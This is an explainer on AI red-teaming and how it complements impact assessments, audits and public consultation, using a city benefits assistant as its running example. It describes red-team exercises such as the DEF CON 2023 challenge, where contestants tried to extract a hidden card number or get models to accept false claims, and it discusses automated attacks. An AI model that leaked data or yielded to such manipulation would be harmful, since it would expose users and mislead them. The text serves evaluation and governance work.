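# Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Third-Party Audits as Complements to AI Red-Teaming

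## Red-teaming, impact assessments, audits and public consultation defined

AI red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail or misbehave so that its flaws can be found and fixed. An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) is a documented process that identifies whom a system may affect and how, and sets safeguards, usually before deployment. An audit examines a system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria and reports a finding. Public consultation is a structured process in which people outside the organisation, especially those the system affects, give views that can influence a decision.

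### One system, four questions

Suppose a city wants to put an AI assistant on its website to advise residents on benefit claims. A resident types in that she has lost her job, rents a flat and looks after her father, and the assistant lists the benefits she could claim and the evidence each one needs. City staff still decide every claim, but a resident who reads that she is unlikely to qualify may never submit one.

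A red team would try to make the assistant fail, perhaps by getting it to reveal another claimant's data, invent a benefit or coach someone through a false claim. The people writing an impact assessment would ask who could be worse off because of the assistant, and what the city will do about it before launch. They might list carers, recent immigrants and people without a smartphone, and require a telephone line staffed by a person. An auditor first needs a standard to test against. If the city has promised correct advice in 95 of every 100 test cases, in every language it supports, the auditor runs the cases and reports whether the assistant meets that standard. In a consultation, the city would ask claimants what they think of the plan, including whether they want the assistant at all. They might care less about an occasional wrong answer than about losing the walk-in advice desk, a concern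 that no test of the software would reveal.

The company that builds the assistant is its developer, and the city, which puts it to use, is its deployer. There may be a second developer, because a small software firm would probably adapt a model from a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The affected community includes everyone whose life the assistant's outputs change, whether or not they use it. For example, the resident's father never sees the website, but he goes without help if the assistant overlooks a carer's benefit.

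Many of the harms at stake are sociotechnical, meaning they arise from a system together with its social setting, so examining the software alone won't reveal them. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021), a study of impact assessment in several fields, illustrates this with facial recognition. A false match can put an innocent person in jail, but the technology can also frighten people away from a protest when it works exactly as intended, and accuracy figures don't measure that harm. Moss, Singh and colleagues point out in *Assembling Accountability, from the Ground Up* (2021) that some harms also stay hidden until someone adds up many cases. Bad advice to one claimant looks like a glitch unless someone notices that a thousand claimants from the same neighbourhood received it too, and that it may be part of a pattern.

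*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) sorts these harms into five kinds, and the benefits assistant could cause any of them. It could describe single mothers as likely cheats (a representational harm), steer eligible people away from money (an allocative harm) or work badly for people who write in halting English (a quality-of-service harm). A violent partner could read a claimant's questions on a shared phone, which is an interpersonal harm. If the city closed its advice desks because the assistant seemed to replace them, that would harm the social system as a whole.

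Assessors cannot measure most of this directly, so they measure stand-ins. Data & Society uses the word "impact" only for these stand-ins. For example, a hiring tool's unequal error rates are an impact that stands in for the harm of being unfairly excluded from a job. Another such measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If the assistant encourages 60 of every 100 people who write in English to apply, and 45 of every 100 who write in Spanish, the ratio for Spanish is 45/60, or 0.75. This ratio doesn't show whether anyone was treated unjustly, because the share of qualified people may differ between the two groups.

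### Where the methods come from

Red teams originated in war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) reports that the Prussian army adopted a tabletop war game in 1812 with blue pieces for its own forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, red stood for the Soviet Union in American simulations. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) reports that the US military was using the term "red team" as early as the 1960s. The National Security Agency brought the idea to computer security in the 1980s, with teams that played the attacker against classified systems. After the attacks of September 2001, the Pentagon set up red teams with the broader task of challenging assumptions and resisting groupthink.

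AI red-teaming is mostly narrower. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), which draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public events, finds that it usually has four steps: organise a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to elicit bad behaviour, then analyse the results to correct the system and test later ones. The third step nearly always consists of entering prompts, by hand or automatically. Practitioners disagree about whether this should be called red-teaming. One cybersecurity specialist told Singh and colleagues that people in security get "really salty" when others apply the term to tests of fairness or ethics. Majumdar and colleagues make nearly the opposite complaint, that AI red teams look for flaws in a finished model and no longer question the plan, as red teams once did. The second complaint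 seems better founded, at least as a description of the field. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia and Oguine, 2026) likewise finds that most existing work focuses on technical benchmarks and attack success rates.

Impact assessment comes from environmental law. Since 1970 the National Environmental Policy Act has required US federal agencies to study the consequences of major projects in advance, and a single study may cover river sediment, traffic, archaeological remains and lost habitat. Assessors typically compare the project with alternatives, including building nothing. Privacy law later adopted the practice. The E-Government Act of 2002 requires US agencies to assess new systems that handle personal information, and Data & Society describes how one agency did so in 2013 for a system that compared the photographs of visa and passport applicants with counterterrorism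 databases. The agency's own chief information coordinator carried out the assessment, and the agency then posted it online. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments Report*, Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) proposed a version for algorithms in government and likened it to an environmental assessment. The International Organization for Standardization later published ISO/IEC 42005, guidance for organisations of any kind, which ISO (2025) describes as covering effects on individuals, groups and society.

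Algorithmic audits draw on two traditions, financial auditing and civil rights testing. In finance, an audit is an official examination of an organisation's accounts by an independent body, and Hasan, Brown and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Bias and Risk Assessments*, want algorithmic audits to stay close to that model. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces the other tradition to the American civil rights movement. In the 1940s and 1950s, civic groups and researchers gathered evidence of discrimination that no statute yet prohibited, hoping to shame or persuade. By the 1970s, the federal housing department was sponsoring large tests in which real people looked for homes, which showed how widely sellers and landlords discriminated against Black applicants. Later researchers used fictitious letters and résumés instead of human testers. Auditors of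 algorithms have automated the method with "sock puppets", programs that impersonate users. For the benefits assistant, an auditor could invent two claimants who differ in only one trait and compare the advice they get.

Much of the confusion about what an AI audit is, and who may call themselves an auditor, comes from the difference between financial auditing and housing testing. Financial auditors work from the client's books with the client's cooperation, while housing testers work without revealing that they are testing.

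Public consultation came to AI largely as part of impact assessment. Data & Society lists it among ten components that such assessments share and distinguishes it from public access, which lets people read a published document but doesn't give them a chance to respond. The civil rights tradition sometimes went further. In the community self-surveys of the 1950s, residents organised the study and collected the data themselves, with support from researchers.

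### Who does the checking, and how much they can see

In a first-party assessment, an organisation assesses itself. In a second-party assessment, a contractor or business partner working for the organisation assesses it, and in a third-party assessment, an independent body does. For example, a test of the benefits assistant is first-party if the software company's own staff run it, second-party if a consultancy hired by the company runs it, and third-party if a university group with no contract with the company runs it. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) makes the same distinctions.

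Other works draw these lines elsewhere, and the differences could mislead a buyer. The consultancy in this example would be an "external" auditor in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) but an "internal" one in *AI auditing* (2024), where any contract with the audited body makes an auditor internal. In *Pragmatic auditing* (2024), a "second-party" audit can come from another team inside the same organisation. Standards bodies use "second-party" for someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a purchaser, as in Electropedia's definition of *second-party conformity assessment activity* (2013). By that definition, the city would be the second party if it tested the assistant before buying it.

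Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, respond to this confusion over labels by examining who chose the auditor, who pays, and who decides what the public gets to read. They cite the hiring-software company HireVue, which hired a consultancy to audit its product and then controlled how the results were released, leading to conflicting accounts of the findings. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible or independent, however useful those audits are to the company.

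Auditors who are independent of a company usually have less access to its systems. An auditor with black-box access can only query the system, while white-box access also allows inspection of internals such as the code and the model's weights, the numbers set by training. *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, describes a range from adversarial black-box audits, done without the company's help, to cooperative white-box audits. Independent audits tend to be closer to the black-box type. Companies have exploited this by rebutting outside audits with design details that, as Data & Society notes, the auditors could not see.

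Access in turn affects assurance, which is how much confidence a reader can justifiably place in an audit's conclusion. An auditor who finds "no sign of bias" after a month with the code, the logs and a well-built set of test cases provides much more assurance than one who finds it after typing fifty questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party audits of leading AI companies, includes a scale of assurance levels. The meaning of "assurance" is also unsettled. Hasan and colleagues use "an assurance" for a type of examination that can end in a grade, whereas an audit, in their usage, must end in a verdict of compliant or non-compliant.

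### Overlapping names

The names of the four processes also overlap. Many large companies have an internal audit department, which *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) would assign to AI risks, so an "audit" may be a review by the company's own staff. Raji and colleagues cite a 2018 study of Facebook's role in Myanmar as an example of a third-party audit, but that study, which a non-profit carried out at Facebook's request, was a human rights impact assessment. They still distinguish the two processes, saying that an audit compares a product with clearly stated expectations, while an impact assessment is more open-ended and considers the trade-offs behind a decision to release.

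Governments have also blurred the terms. NTIA counts both audits and red-teaming as independent evaluations. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to disclose their adversarial testing, and Singh and colleagues read this as making red-teaming part of model evaluation. A US executive order of October 2023 defined AI red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled environment and with the developer's collaboration, but the order is no longer in force. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) says that what counts as AI red-teaming "remains fuzzy". An international specification with agreed definitions entered development in April 2025, according to its ISO/IEC project entry (2025).

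### The 2023 case for using them together

In 2023 red-teaming had the attention of the White House, which backed a public exercise at the DEF CON hacker convention that August. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and Metcalf (2023), in *Can We Red Team Our Way to AI Accountability?*, objected within days that red-teaming "is not a plan": it finds flaws in plans that somebody else must already have. They then joined Sorelle Friedler and Brian J. Chen in a policy brief, which the research institute Data & Society published in October. In it Friedler, Singh and colleagues, in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, argue that red-teaming works well on specific vulnerabilities in a technical system, and poorly on harms that arise once people and institutions start to use it. They make four recommendations:

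1. Use red-teaming alongside other tools, including algorithmic impact assessments, external audits and public consultation. It is weaker than other approaches on subtle sociotechnical problems and cannot replace public oversight.
2. Give outsiders transparent access to the system. Openness and disclosure make an assessment more thorough and easier to trust, and they raise the odds of finding failures that nobody thought to look for.
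3. State what the exercise can and cannot assess. A red team has no good way to test for a contested notion such as fairness, and its sponsors should admit as much.
4. Pair the exercise with the means to repair what it finds. The staff, money and lines of authority should be in place before the red team starts.

A city that red-teamed its benefits assistant a week before launch, with no budget for changes, would fail the fourth test no matter how skilled its testers were.

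The brief draws on fieldwork at DEF CON, interviews and a literature review. This evidence gives decent support to the claim that red-teaming leaves gaps, but much weaker support to the claim that the other three methods fill them, because Friedler and colleagues did not compare the four methods on the same system. Two of the brief's authors, Singh and Metcalf, had already helped to write *Assembling Accountability*, which recommends impact assessments but concedes that their effect on real harms "remains uncertain". Raji and colleagues think audits are unlikely to make anyone accountable unless lawmakers also decide who picks the auditors, what the auditors may see and what must happen after they report.

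## What red-teaming can and cannot show

A red-team exercise produces a list of failures and the inputs that caused them. The decisions organisers make before the first attack largely determine what anyone can conclude from that list, so this section follows one exercise from start to finish.

### An exercise from start to finish

If the city red-teams its benefits assistant, it first has to choose which harms to look for. Testers need a specific goal, such as "get it to reveal another claimant's address", rather than "check that the assistant is safe". *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, a paper by five researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, lists questions that organisers should settle at this point, including which version of the model they are testing, which safeguards are running, why they chose this vulnerability over others, and how much risk they would accept. The paper also separates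 harms that nearly everyone recognises, such as a leak of private data, from harms that people dispute, such as hate speech. Of the 104 research papers the researchers surveyed, 69 dealt only with disputed harms and 19 only with agreed ones, a split they consider lopsided.

Next the city recruits testers. The practitioners Singh and colleagues interviewed wanted some testers who know how AI models break, some who know the subject, and some who know the users' culture. For the city, that might mean a security engineer, a welfare adviser who would spot a misquoted rule, and some claimants. Local knowledge can expose failures that engineers would not think to look for. One community college student asked a model about her small home town in India and got only a general reply.

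Pay and contracts affect what testers find and report. When the AI developer Anthropic hired crowdworkers to attack a model, some wrote one template and swapped words in it to finish more tasks. Singh and colleagues report that contracted red-teamers often chose not to raise a safety problem with the company, because they might want to write about it later and feared breaching their non-disclosure agreement.

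The rules for what counts as a failure should be set before testing, since people disagree about them even in good faith. Alvarado Garcia and Oguine heard from practitioners who could not decide whether a model that supplies the lyrics of an Ed Sheeran song has infringed copyright, or whether a question about smoking cannabis is harmful when the law differs from country to country. Others wondered how to score a model that agrees to give dangerous instructions and then gives fictional ones that would not work. The city could avoid some of these disagreements by counting any statement about eligibility that contradicts its published rules as a failure, even if the assistant adds that the resident should check.

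Testers attack the system, usually by typing prompts, and record each prompt, each reply and the system's version so that others can repeat the result. Most of the practitioners in Singh and colleagues' study would do this shortly before launch, after the other assessments are complete. A cybersecurity specialist told the researchers that red teams are "for the stuff you haven't considered", and that much of what AI companies call red-teaming is ordinary testing they should have done already. An expert in auditing algorithms disagreed about the timing and wanted a second evaluation after launch. He said that people trying to break a product before its release are not using it in their daily lives, so they learn little about its real effects.

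After the attack, people, software or both grade each reply against the rules. It is sensible to have two people grade some of the same replies to see how often they disagree.

The problems a red team finds are hard to fix. Software companies can often patch a security hole, but one governance expert told Singh and colleagues that an AI model has no "definitive patch". Developers can add filters, change the software around the model, or adjust the model with further training, but they are unlikely to retrain a large model from scratch in response to a red team's report. The city has fewer options, because it can change the assistant's instructions but not the underlying model. More generally, an industry researcher said that the people who know how to reduce a harm work far upstream of those with the power to do it.

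Finally, the testers repeat the attacks that worked, try new variations, and ask ordinary questions to see whether the repair has damaged anything else. Majumdar and colleagues include this check in their account of good practice. It matters because repairs can cause new problems. Developers have tried to make image generators less stereotyped by adding demographic terms to users' prompts, and Singh and colleagues connect that strategy with the images of multiracial Nazi-era soldiers that Google's Gemini produced. Similarly, if a city stops its assistant from discussing fraud, the assistant may also stop telling honest claimants how to correct mistakes on their forms.

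### DEF CON 2023

In August 2023, the organisers of the Generative Red Team Challenge ran this procedure, up to the grading, on an unusually large scale. Over two and a half days at DEF CON in Las Vegas, 2,244 people tested eight large language models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. The organisers' announcement, Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, reports 164,208 messages (slightly fewer than in its headline) in 17,469 conversations. Each person averaged about eight conversations, with about nine messages in each.

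Participants worked at 156 laptops in 50-minute slots, completing as many of 21 challenges as they could. The challenges included getting a model to make an arithmetic mistake, invent a mountain range, give false information about a political event, claim to be a licensed therapist, or assert that one group of people is worth less than another. Judges awarded points for successful submissions, and the top three scorers each won a graphics processor worth about $4,500.

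Friedler and colleagues report more than 1,000 submissions for each challenge. The most popular challenge, getting the model to reveal a hidden credit card number, drew more than 2,000, of which more than 1,000 succeeded. Judges accepted about half of all submissions. With 21 challenges, there would be more than 21,000 submissions, which is a little hard to reconcile with the organisers' count of 17,469 conversations. Perhaps some conversations produced several submissions.

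Contestants were trying to make the models fail and submitted the attempts they thought had worked, so the one-in-two success rate does not mean that the models failed half the time. The rate also does not describe any particular model. According to the organisers' later report, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), some companies supplied research models with little safety training while others supplied whole systems with extra layers of protection, and the data did not label which was which.

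In the same report, the most successful strategies were hard to distinguish from normal chatbot use. A person who sounded sure of a false claim could get a model to agree with it, so an ordinary user might do the same by accident. This gives the city a reason to test what happens when a resident confidently misstates the rules.

The 21 challenges could not reveal harms the organisers had not foreseen, because the organisers wrote the list in advance and contestants scored by producing something on it. A contestant who noticed a model steering older people away from medical care, for example, would have had no challenge to enter it under, and the time limit would have given her a reason to move on. Friedler and colleagues say the format ruled out "unknown unknowns", and some participants thought that it therefore wasn't red-teaming at all. The fixed list did let thousands of newcomers start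 quickly, and it gave the judges a common standard.

Leaving the task open does not guarantee discoveries either. Anthropic told its crowdworkers to make the model behave badly, let them judge what was harmful, and published 38,961 of their attacks. But the Carnegie Mellon paper *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* points out that people with limited time kept returning to areas where harmful replies were easy to get, and harder areas may have gone untested.

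The organisers of the 2024 event used a different design and tested a single model, OLMo. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the new exercise as "less flashy and more procedural" and says it simulated a realistic evaluation, whereas the first had rewarded one-off prompts. A panel from OLMo's own safety programme considered changes to the model's documentation. Participants earned cash bounties for showing that the public needed to know more about the model's purpose, abilities or hazards, according to *To Err is AI* (2024). This is closer to a usable process for fixing problems, but the developer's representatives still judge complaints about their own model.

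### The conditions for a useful exercise

Besides its four recommendations, the 2023 brief by Friedler and colleagues gives the conditions under which red-teaming works or fails.

| Red-teaming works when | Red-teaming fails when |
|---|---|
| Everyone can agree that a flaw is a flaw, such as a leaked card number | The question is contested or too complex for a yes or no, such as whether a system is "fair" |
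| Outsiders have full access and the organisers disclose what they find | Only insiders take part |
| It belongs to a broader assessment | The sponsor wants a seal of approval |
| The sponsor has committed staff, money and a plan for repairs | Nobody has the means or the authority to act on the results |

The first condition, that success be clearly defined, is in tension with another of the brief's aims. Friedler and colleagues also want broad public participation to bring unexpected failures to light, and a tight definition of success limits what participants can look for. DEF CON was open to a wide range of people, but its 21 fixed challenges restricted what they could find. A city could split the time between a session on named failures, such as data leaks, and one in which claimants and advisers report whatever worries them. The city would have to accept that the second session's results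 would be harder to grade.

Singh and colleagues warn that some companies may run easier or fewer tests if they must publish every result, and that a published flaw can help an attacker before anyone has fixed it. Computer security has a workable compromise, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the system's owner first and publishes it after allowing time for a repair.

Exercises seem to go wrong most often in the last row of the table. An outside expert who had taken part in one told Singh and colleagues that the developers had talked of perhaps using his prompts to update their safety filters, but he never learned whether they did. Other contracted testers rarely heard what became of their findings.

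### What red teams find that other checks miss

The best evidence for red-teaming comes from *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, a paper by Carnegie Mellon researchers whose subtitle asks whether the practice is "security theater". It examines six exercises in detail: DEF CON 2023 and company tests of Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. Developers had already evaluated all of these models in other ways, for example with automatic toxicity scores, human ratings and question-and-answer benchmarks. Every red team still found harmful behaviour that these more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

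The six are a small, old sample. The researchers also had to rely on what companies chose to publish, and companies may be more willing to publicise a red team that found something. Still, six out of six is reasonable evidence, and the result makes sense because a tester can follow up an odd reply, whereas a benchmark is limited to the questions its makers thought of.

Finding a problem may lead to little action. None of the same six cases led to a decision not to release the model. Only half of the reports included specific examples of harmful behaviour, none gave the full cost, and outsiders often could not tell whether the developers had dealt with the risks. Time and money also varied widely, so a statement that a model was red-teamed does not show how much testing was done. In two cases the testing ran for six or seven months before release, while crowdworkers and DEF CON visitors had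 30 to 50 minutes per task.

A red team's great advantage over a questionnaire is that it produces a test an engineer can run again. An official filling in a form can honestly answer that a system protects personal data because the contract requires it. A transcript in which the assistant prints a claimant's address shows that it does not. Sometimes the transcript also points to the cause. When Google DeepMind's researchers attacked one of their own models, they found that one offensive joke appeared hundreds of times in its training data, and they recommended deleting it.

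Red-teaming can also expose failures that occur without malice from the user. In Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge, contestants looked for innocent-sounding requests that made image generators produce harmful images. A request for people eating fried chicken and watermelon produced racist stereotypes. A specialist in human rights impact assessment told Singh and colleagues that she uses red-teaming in her own assessments as evidence that a system may affect freedom of expression or fair conditions at work, which she could otherwise only predict.

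### How the testers' materials narrow the search

Red teams often reuse prompt datasets written by others, so the choices behind those datasets spread widely. For their 2026 study, Alvarado Garcia, Oguine and their co-authors interviewed 22 people who create such datasets or build on them. The researchers found candidates through public repositories of datasets and papers, ranked them by downloads, citations and similar signs of influence, and invited 76.

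Twenty of the 22 saw red-teaming as a search problem, in which they try to cover as much of an endless space of prompts as possible. Nineteen worked only with single prompts and single replies, although real users hold conversations. The study cites research in which some models became 71% more vulnerable after a five-turn exchange in English. None of the 22 had worked on red-teaming with experts from outside computer science, although several said it would help. They also tended to test for harm to people in general, without asking whether a teenager or an elderly person would face a different risk.

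Ten of the 22 participants reused existing datasets, along with the judgments about what is harmful that went into them. One favoured prompts about illegal acts over fake news about celebrities because he thought illegal acts were more serious. His choice is defensible, but anyone who later reports a score on his data adopts it too, probably without knowing. Another participant disagreed with how a well-known collection labelled copyright violations and removed 100 prompts from it. Several complained of repetition, and one dataset contained many rewordings of the same harmful act.

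All the interviewees had computer science backgrounds, 15 were doctoral students, and only three came from industry. The study is therefore good evidence about the published datasets but weaker evidence about company red teams, which may well employ doctors, lawyers or linguists. A city that buys a test built on public prompts should assume that nobody wrote them with benefit claimants in mind.

### Why a clean exercise does not give a failure rate

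Suppose the testers try 1,000 prompts and the assistant handles every one correctly. Even under ideal conditions, this result would not show that failures are too rare to matter.

Let p be the true chance of failure on any one use. If the trials are independent of each other, the chance that n of them all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

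(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, n tests would all pass less than one time in twenty.

With 1,000 clean trials, the bound is 3/1,000, or 0.3%, so an assistant that passed all of them could still fail 3,000 times in a million uses. The city would need three million clean trials to lower the bound to one failure in a million. A single failure among the 1,000 would raise the bound to about 0.47%.

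All this assumes that the trials are independent and randomly sampled from the uses the city cares about. Red-teaming usually breaks both assumptions. If the 1,000 prompts are 20 questions, each reworded 50 times, and the assistant treats every version of a question alike, the city has only 20 independent trials, and the exact bound is about 14%.

The lack of random sampling matters more, because testers choose prompts they expect to cause trouble, while residents ask questions to learn something. If 40% of a red team's attacks succeed and one real question in 10,000 resembles those attacks, a million uses will include 100 such questions and about 40 failures of this type. If one in 100 does, there will be about 4,000 failures. The attack success rate is 40% in both cases, so the city cannot use it to determine which one applies.

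Red-team results can also understate the problems in ordinary use. An assistant might resist all 1,000 attacks yet misstate the carers' benefit in 2% of ordinary conversations, which would mean 20,000 wrong answers in a million conversations. A red team looking for data leaks would not have asked about the benefit. Singh and colleagues make the general point that red-team data cannot substitute for the rate of violations in normal use. A successful attack also causes harm only if somebody receives the bad output and is worse off for it.

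A low success rate also needs careful reading because a determined attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and one success is enough to leak claimants' records.

After a workshop with testers from government, universities and companies, CSET (2025) wrote that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. Its results also go out of date when a new model version is released or a filter changes. A city that wants to know how often residents get wrong answers should grade a random sample of real conversations, with proper privacy protection.

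Red teams can do better at comparisons. CSET suggests testing the same model with and without its safeguards to see whether they make a difference. The research organisation RAND published a study with a similar design in 2024. Teams role-played planning a biological attack, some with access to a language model and some without, and the researchers compared their plans. Both designs measure the effect of one change when other things are equal, but neither measures how often harm occurs in the world.

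### Automated red-teaming in 2026

Automation greatly increases the number of trials. One model writes test prompts, the system under test answers them, and a third program, often another language model, grades the answers. The results can guide the next round. Google DeepMind introduced a version of this in February 2022 that, according to Singh and colleagues, tested roughly ten times as many prompts as Anthropic's crowdworkers did.

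By the time of Alvarado Garcia and Oguine's 2026 study, researchers routinely used language models to grade output, mainly because no one could read it all. One interviewee had helped run a competition with more than two million interactions. Only eight of the 22 interviewees reported any human grading or inspection, though most of them still trusted human judgement more. They complained that automatic graders could score the same prompt differently at different times, that good ones were expensive, and that researchers often adopted them without checking them first. One laboratory lost access to OpenAI's models because its safety tests had triggered the company's rules against harmful content.

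Anthropic wrote in 2024 that automated attacks might be less novel and creative than those people devise, and a practitioner interviewed in 2023 doubted that machines would ever match human coverage. Both were talking about much weaker models than today's, so their opinions may not hold for current tools. The better reasons for caution have little to do with the attacking model's ability. Attack prompts are not a random sample of residents' questions, however many are used. An automated system also won't check for the closure of an advice desk unless somebody has given it a reason to.

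Graders' mistakes also matter more as the number of replies grows. Suppose an automatic grader checks 100,000 of the assistant's replies, of which 100 are harmful. It flags 90 of those, but also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless replies, which adds 999 false alarms. The city then needs someone who knows the benefit rules to read all 1,089 flagged replies, about one in twelve of which is harmful.

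## How to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment

Laws and guides divide the work of an impact assessment differently, but a workable order has nine steps: decide whether the system needs one, describe the system and its purpose, list the people it affects, identify the harms, compare alternatives, set safeguards, decide whether to proceed, publish, and review. Timing matters because comparing alternatives is close to pointless once the organisation has signed a contract for one of them.

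### Deciding whether to assess

An organisation can assess every algorithm it uses or only those it considers risky. Assessing everything takes more staff time than most organisations have. Assessing only the risky systems saves time, but the organisation has to look at a system before it can know how risky it is. Straatman, Muis and colleagues (2024) describe this problem in *FRAIA in action*, after guiding Dutch government bodies through the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA), a questionnaire that Utrecht University wrote for the interior ministry. Some of the bodies could not tell whether their software counted as an algorithm, or whether it affected anyone's rights. All of them saw a need for a short preliminary scan.

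The city with the benefits assistant could write such a scan in an afternoon. The questions could be whether the system's output can cause someone to lose money, housing or care, whether people can avoid the system, and whether anyone would notice a mistake. The assistant's mistakes would be hard to notice, because there is no record of a resident who never applies. Canada's federal government uses a much longer questionnaire that produces a score. Exemptions should be few, because Data & Society expects organisations to shift their activities to fit any broad exemption. If the city exempted "information services", for example, the assistant would be exempt.

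Timing is harder to get right. Assessors have little to examine before the main design choices are made, and a developer in the Dutch pilots complained of "a risk of a catch-22". But if they wait until just before launch, they can recommend only small changes. The city could assess the system twice, once before it invites bids and again when it has a working version to test.

The organization should write down at the start who ordered the assessment, who will own the document and which decision it will inform. Some of the Dutch bodies had not thought about this, and for them the exercise was mostly an introduction to the questionnaire.

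### Describing the system and the people it affects

The description should cover both how the system works and how staff will use it. For the assistant, that means the underlying model, the benefit rules it uses, the languages it supports, the records it keeps and the expected number of conversations.

Defining the purpose takes more thought than people expect. A purpose such as "raise the share of eligible carers who claim" gives assessors something to measure and leaves open whether an assistant is the best way to do it, whereas "give residents advice" would justify almost any design. One Dutch participant spent a long time on this question and found that a clear answer made the rest of the form easier.

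The developer should attend some of the meetings, because deployers often cannot answer the technical questions. In the Dutch pilots, developers' attendance helped officials better understand their own algorithms. Several developers pointed out that they would have to bill for the time, so the city should put attendance in the contract.

The list of people should cover the whole affected community, including the staff at the walk-in advice desk. People may dispute who belongs on it. In environmental assessments, for example, landowners, hunters, tribal organisations and chambers of commerce compete for influence as the "public", according to Data & Society. Officials working alone will probably miss some groups, so it is better to consult residents now than after the draft is finished.

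### Ranking the harms

Assessors next write down what could go wrong for each group, preferably as a chain of events. An entry like "bias" is too vague to act on. A better entry is "the assistant tells a part-time worker that she cannot claim as a carer, she does not apply, and she falls behind on her rent", because it shows several points at which the city could intervene.

Each harm then needs a judgement of its likelihood, severity and reversibility. Assessors can express these in words or in numbers. Words are quick and avoid false precision, but "unlikely" may mean one in ten to a lawyer and one in a million to an engineer. Even rough numbers bring such disagreements into the open. Suppose the city expects 200,000 conversations a year and its assessors make these guesses:

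| Harm | Likelihood per conversation | Cases a year | Severity | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong opening hours | 1 in 100 | 2,000 | Low | Yes |
| Eligible carer wrongly discouraged | 1 in 1,000 | 200 | High | Partly: the city can backdate a payment but cannot undo an eviction |
| Address disclosed to a violent former partner | 1 in 100,000 | 2 | Very high | No |

It is better to keep likelihood and severity in separate columns than to score each from 1 to 5 and multiply them, as is common. Multiplying gives wrong opening hours (5 × 1) and the disclosed address (1 × 5) the same score of 5, even though disclosing the address is much more harmful. It is also better to require a safeguard for any severe, irreversible harm, however rare.

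The guesses should rest on whatever evidence exists, such as complaints about the current service, research on similar systems, and red-team transcripts.

### How a measure can drift from the harm

Once the city has a list of harms, it needs stand-in measures, called impacts, to track them. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* that people construct impacts to give engineers, officials and lawyers something they can all discuss and act on, and that an impact can gradually stop reflecting the harm it stands for.

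Water pollution shows why an impact assessment needs several kinds of expertise. Environmental assessors estimate how much a project will raise the level of pollutants in a river above what it would otherwise be. They don't directly measure the harm to people downstream, who suffer illness, ruined crops and the loss of a place to swim. A chemist can trace a toxin through groundwater, a clinician knows what it does to the body, and a developmental psychologist knows how it affects children's learning. If nobody connects the pollutant level to these harms, the project may meet its pollution target while the harm continues.

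The same thing could easily happen with the benefits assistant. Suppose the city worries that carers will miss out on money, and measures the assistant by the share of test questions it answers correctly. The test has 900 simple questions and 100 about carers. At first the assistant correctly answers 820 of the simple questions and 80 of those about carers, which is 90% overall. The developer then raises the score to 96%, with 885 simple questions answered correctly but only 75 about carers, so carers are worse off.

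Reporting the carers' questions separately would help, but the harm from a wrong answer would still vary from carer to carer. One might ring a friend who knows the rules, while another might lose her flat. Metcalf and colleagues make the general point that harms depend on a person's circumstances, whereas impacts are standardised to apply to everyone.

They also point out that what counts as an impact depends on who has to answer for it. If the contract makes the developer responsible for accuracy, accuracy becomes an impact with a target and a monthly report. Closing the advice desk is the city's own choice, and if no one has the power to question the city about it, the closure may never appear in the assessment.

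Measurement can still be useful. Metcalf and colleagues want assessors to keep measures as close as possible to the harms, and to agree on them with affected communities and experts from several fields. For the assistant, a closer measure would be how many eligible carers claim. The city would have to survey residents to find out, which costs more than running a test set.

### Comparing alternatives, including not building

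Assessors have to estimate what would happen without the project, because its effects are differences from that baseline. Metcalf and colleagues call this as much a thought experiment as an empirical exercise.

Data & Society describes how consultants carried out an impact assessment in Wyoming in 2014, when Anadarko Petroleum wanted to put dozens of gas wells on 1,840 acres of federal land. Fieldworkers first recorded the condition of the air, soil and water, along with vulnerable species and historic remains. The consultants then compared the company's plan with a smaller one and with no construction, allowing for changes such as erosion that would happen anyway. The city needs a similar baseline, including a count of how many carers claim before launch, so that it can tell whether the assistant helped.

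Suppose 1,000 carers qualify and 600 claim. The city estimates that the assistant would bring in 150 more but wrongly put off 50 of the 600, making 700 claims in total. Hiring two more advisers for the same money would bring in 90 and put off nobody, making 690. The assistant would produce ten more claims than the advisers, but 50 carers who would have claimed without it would miss out.

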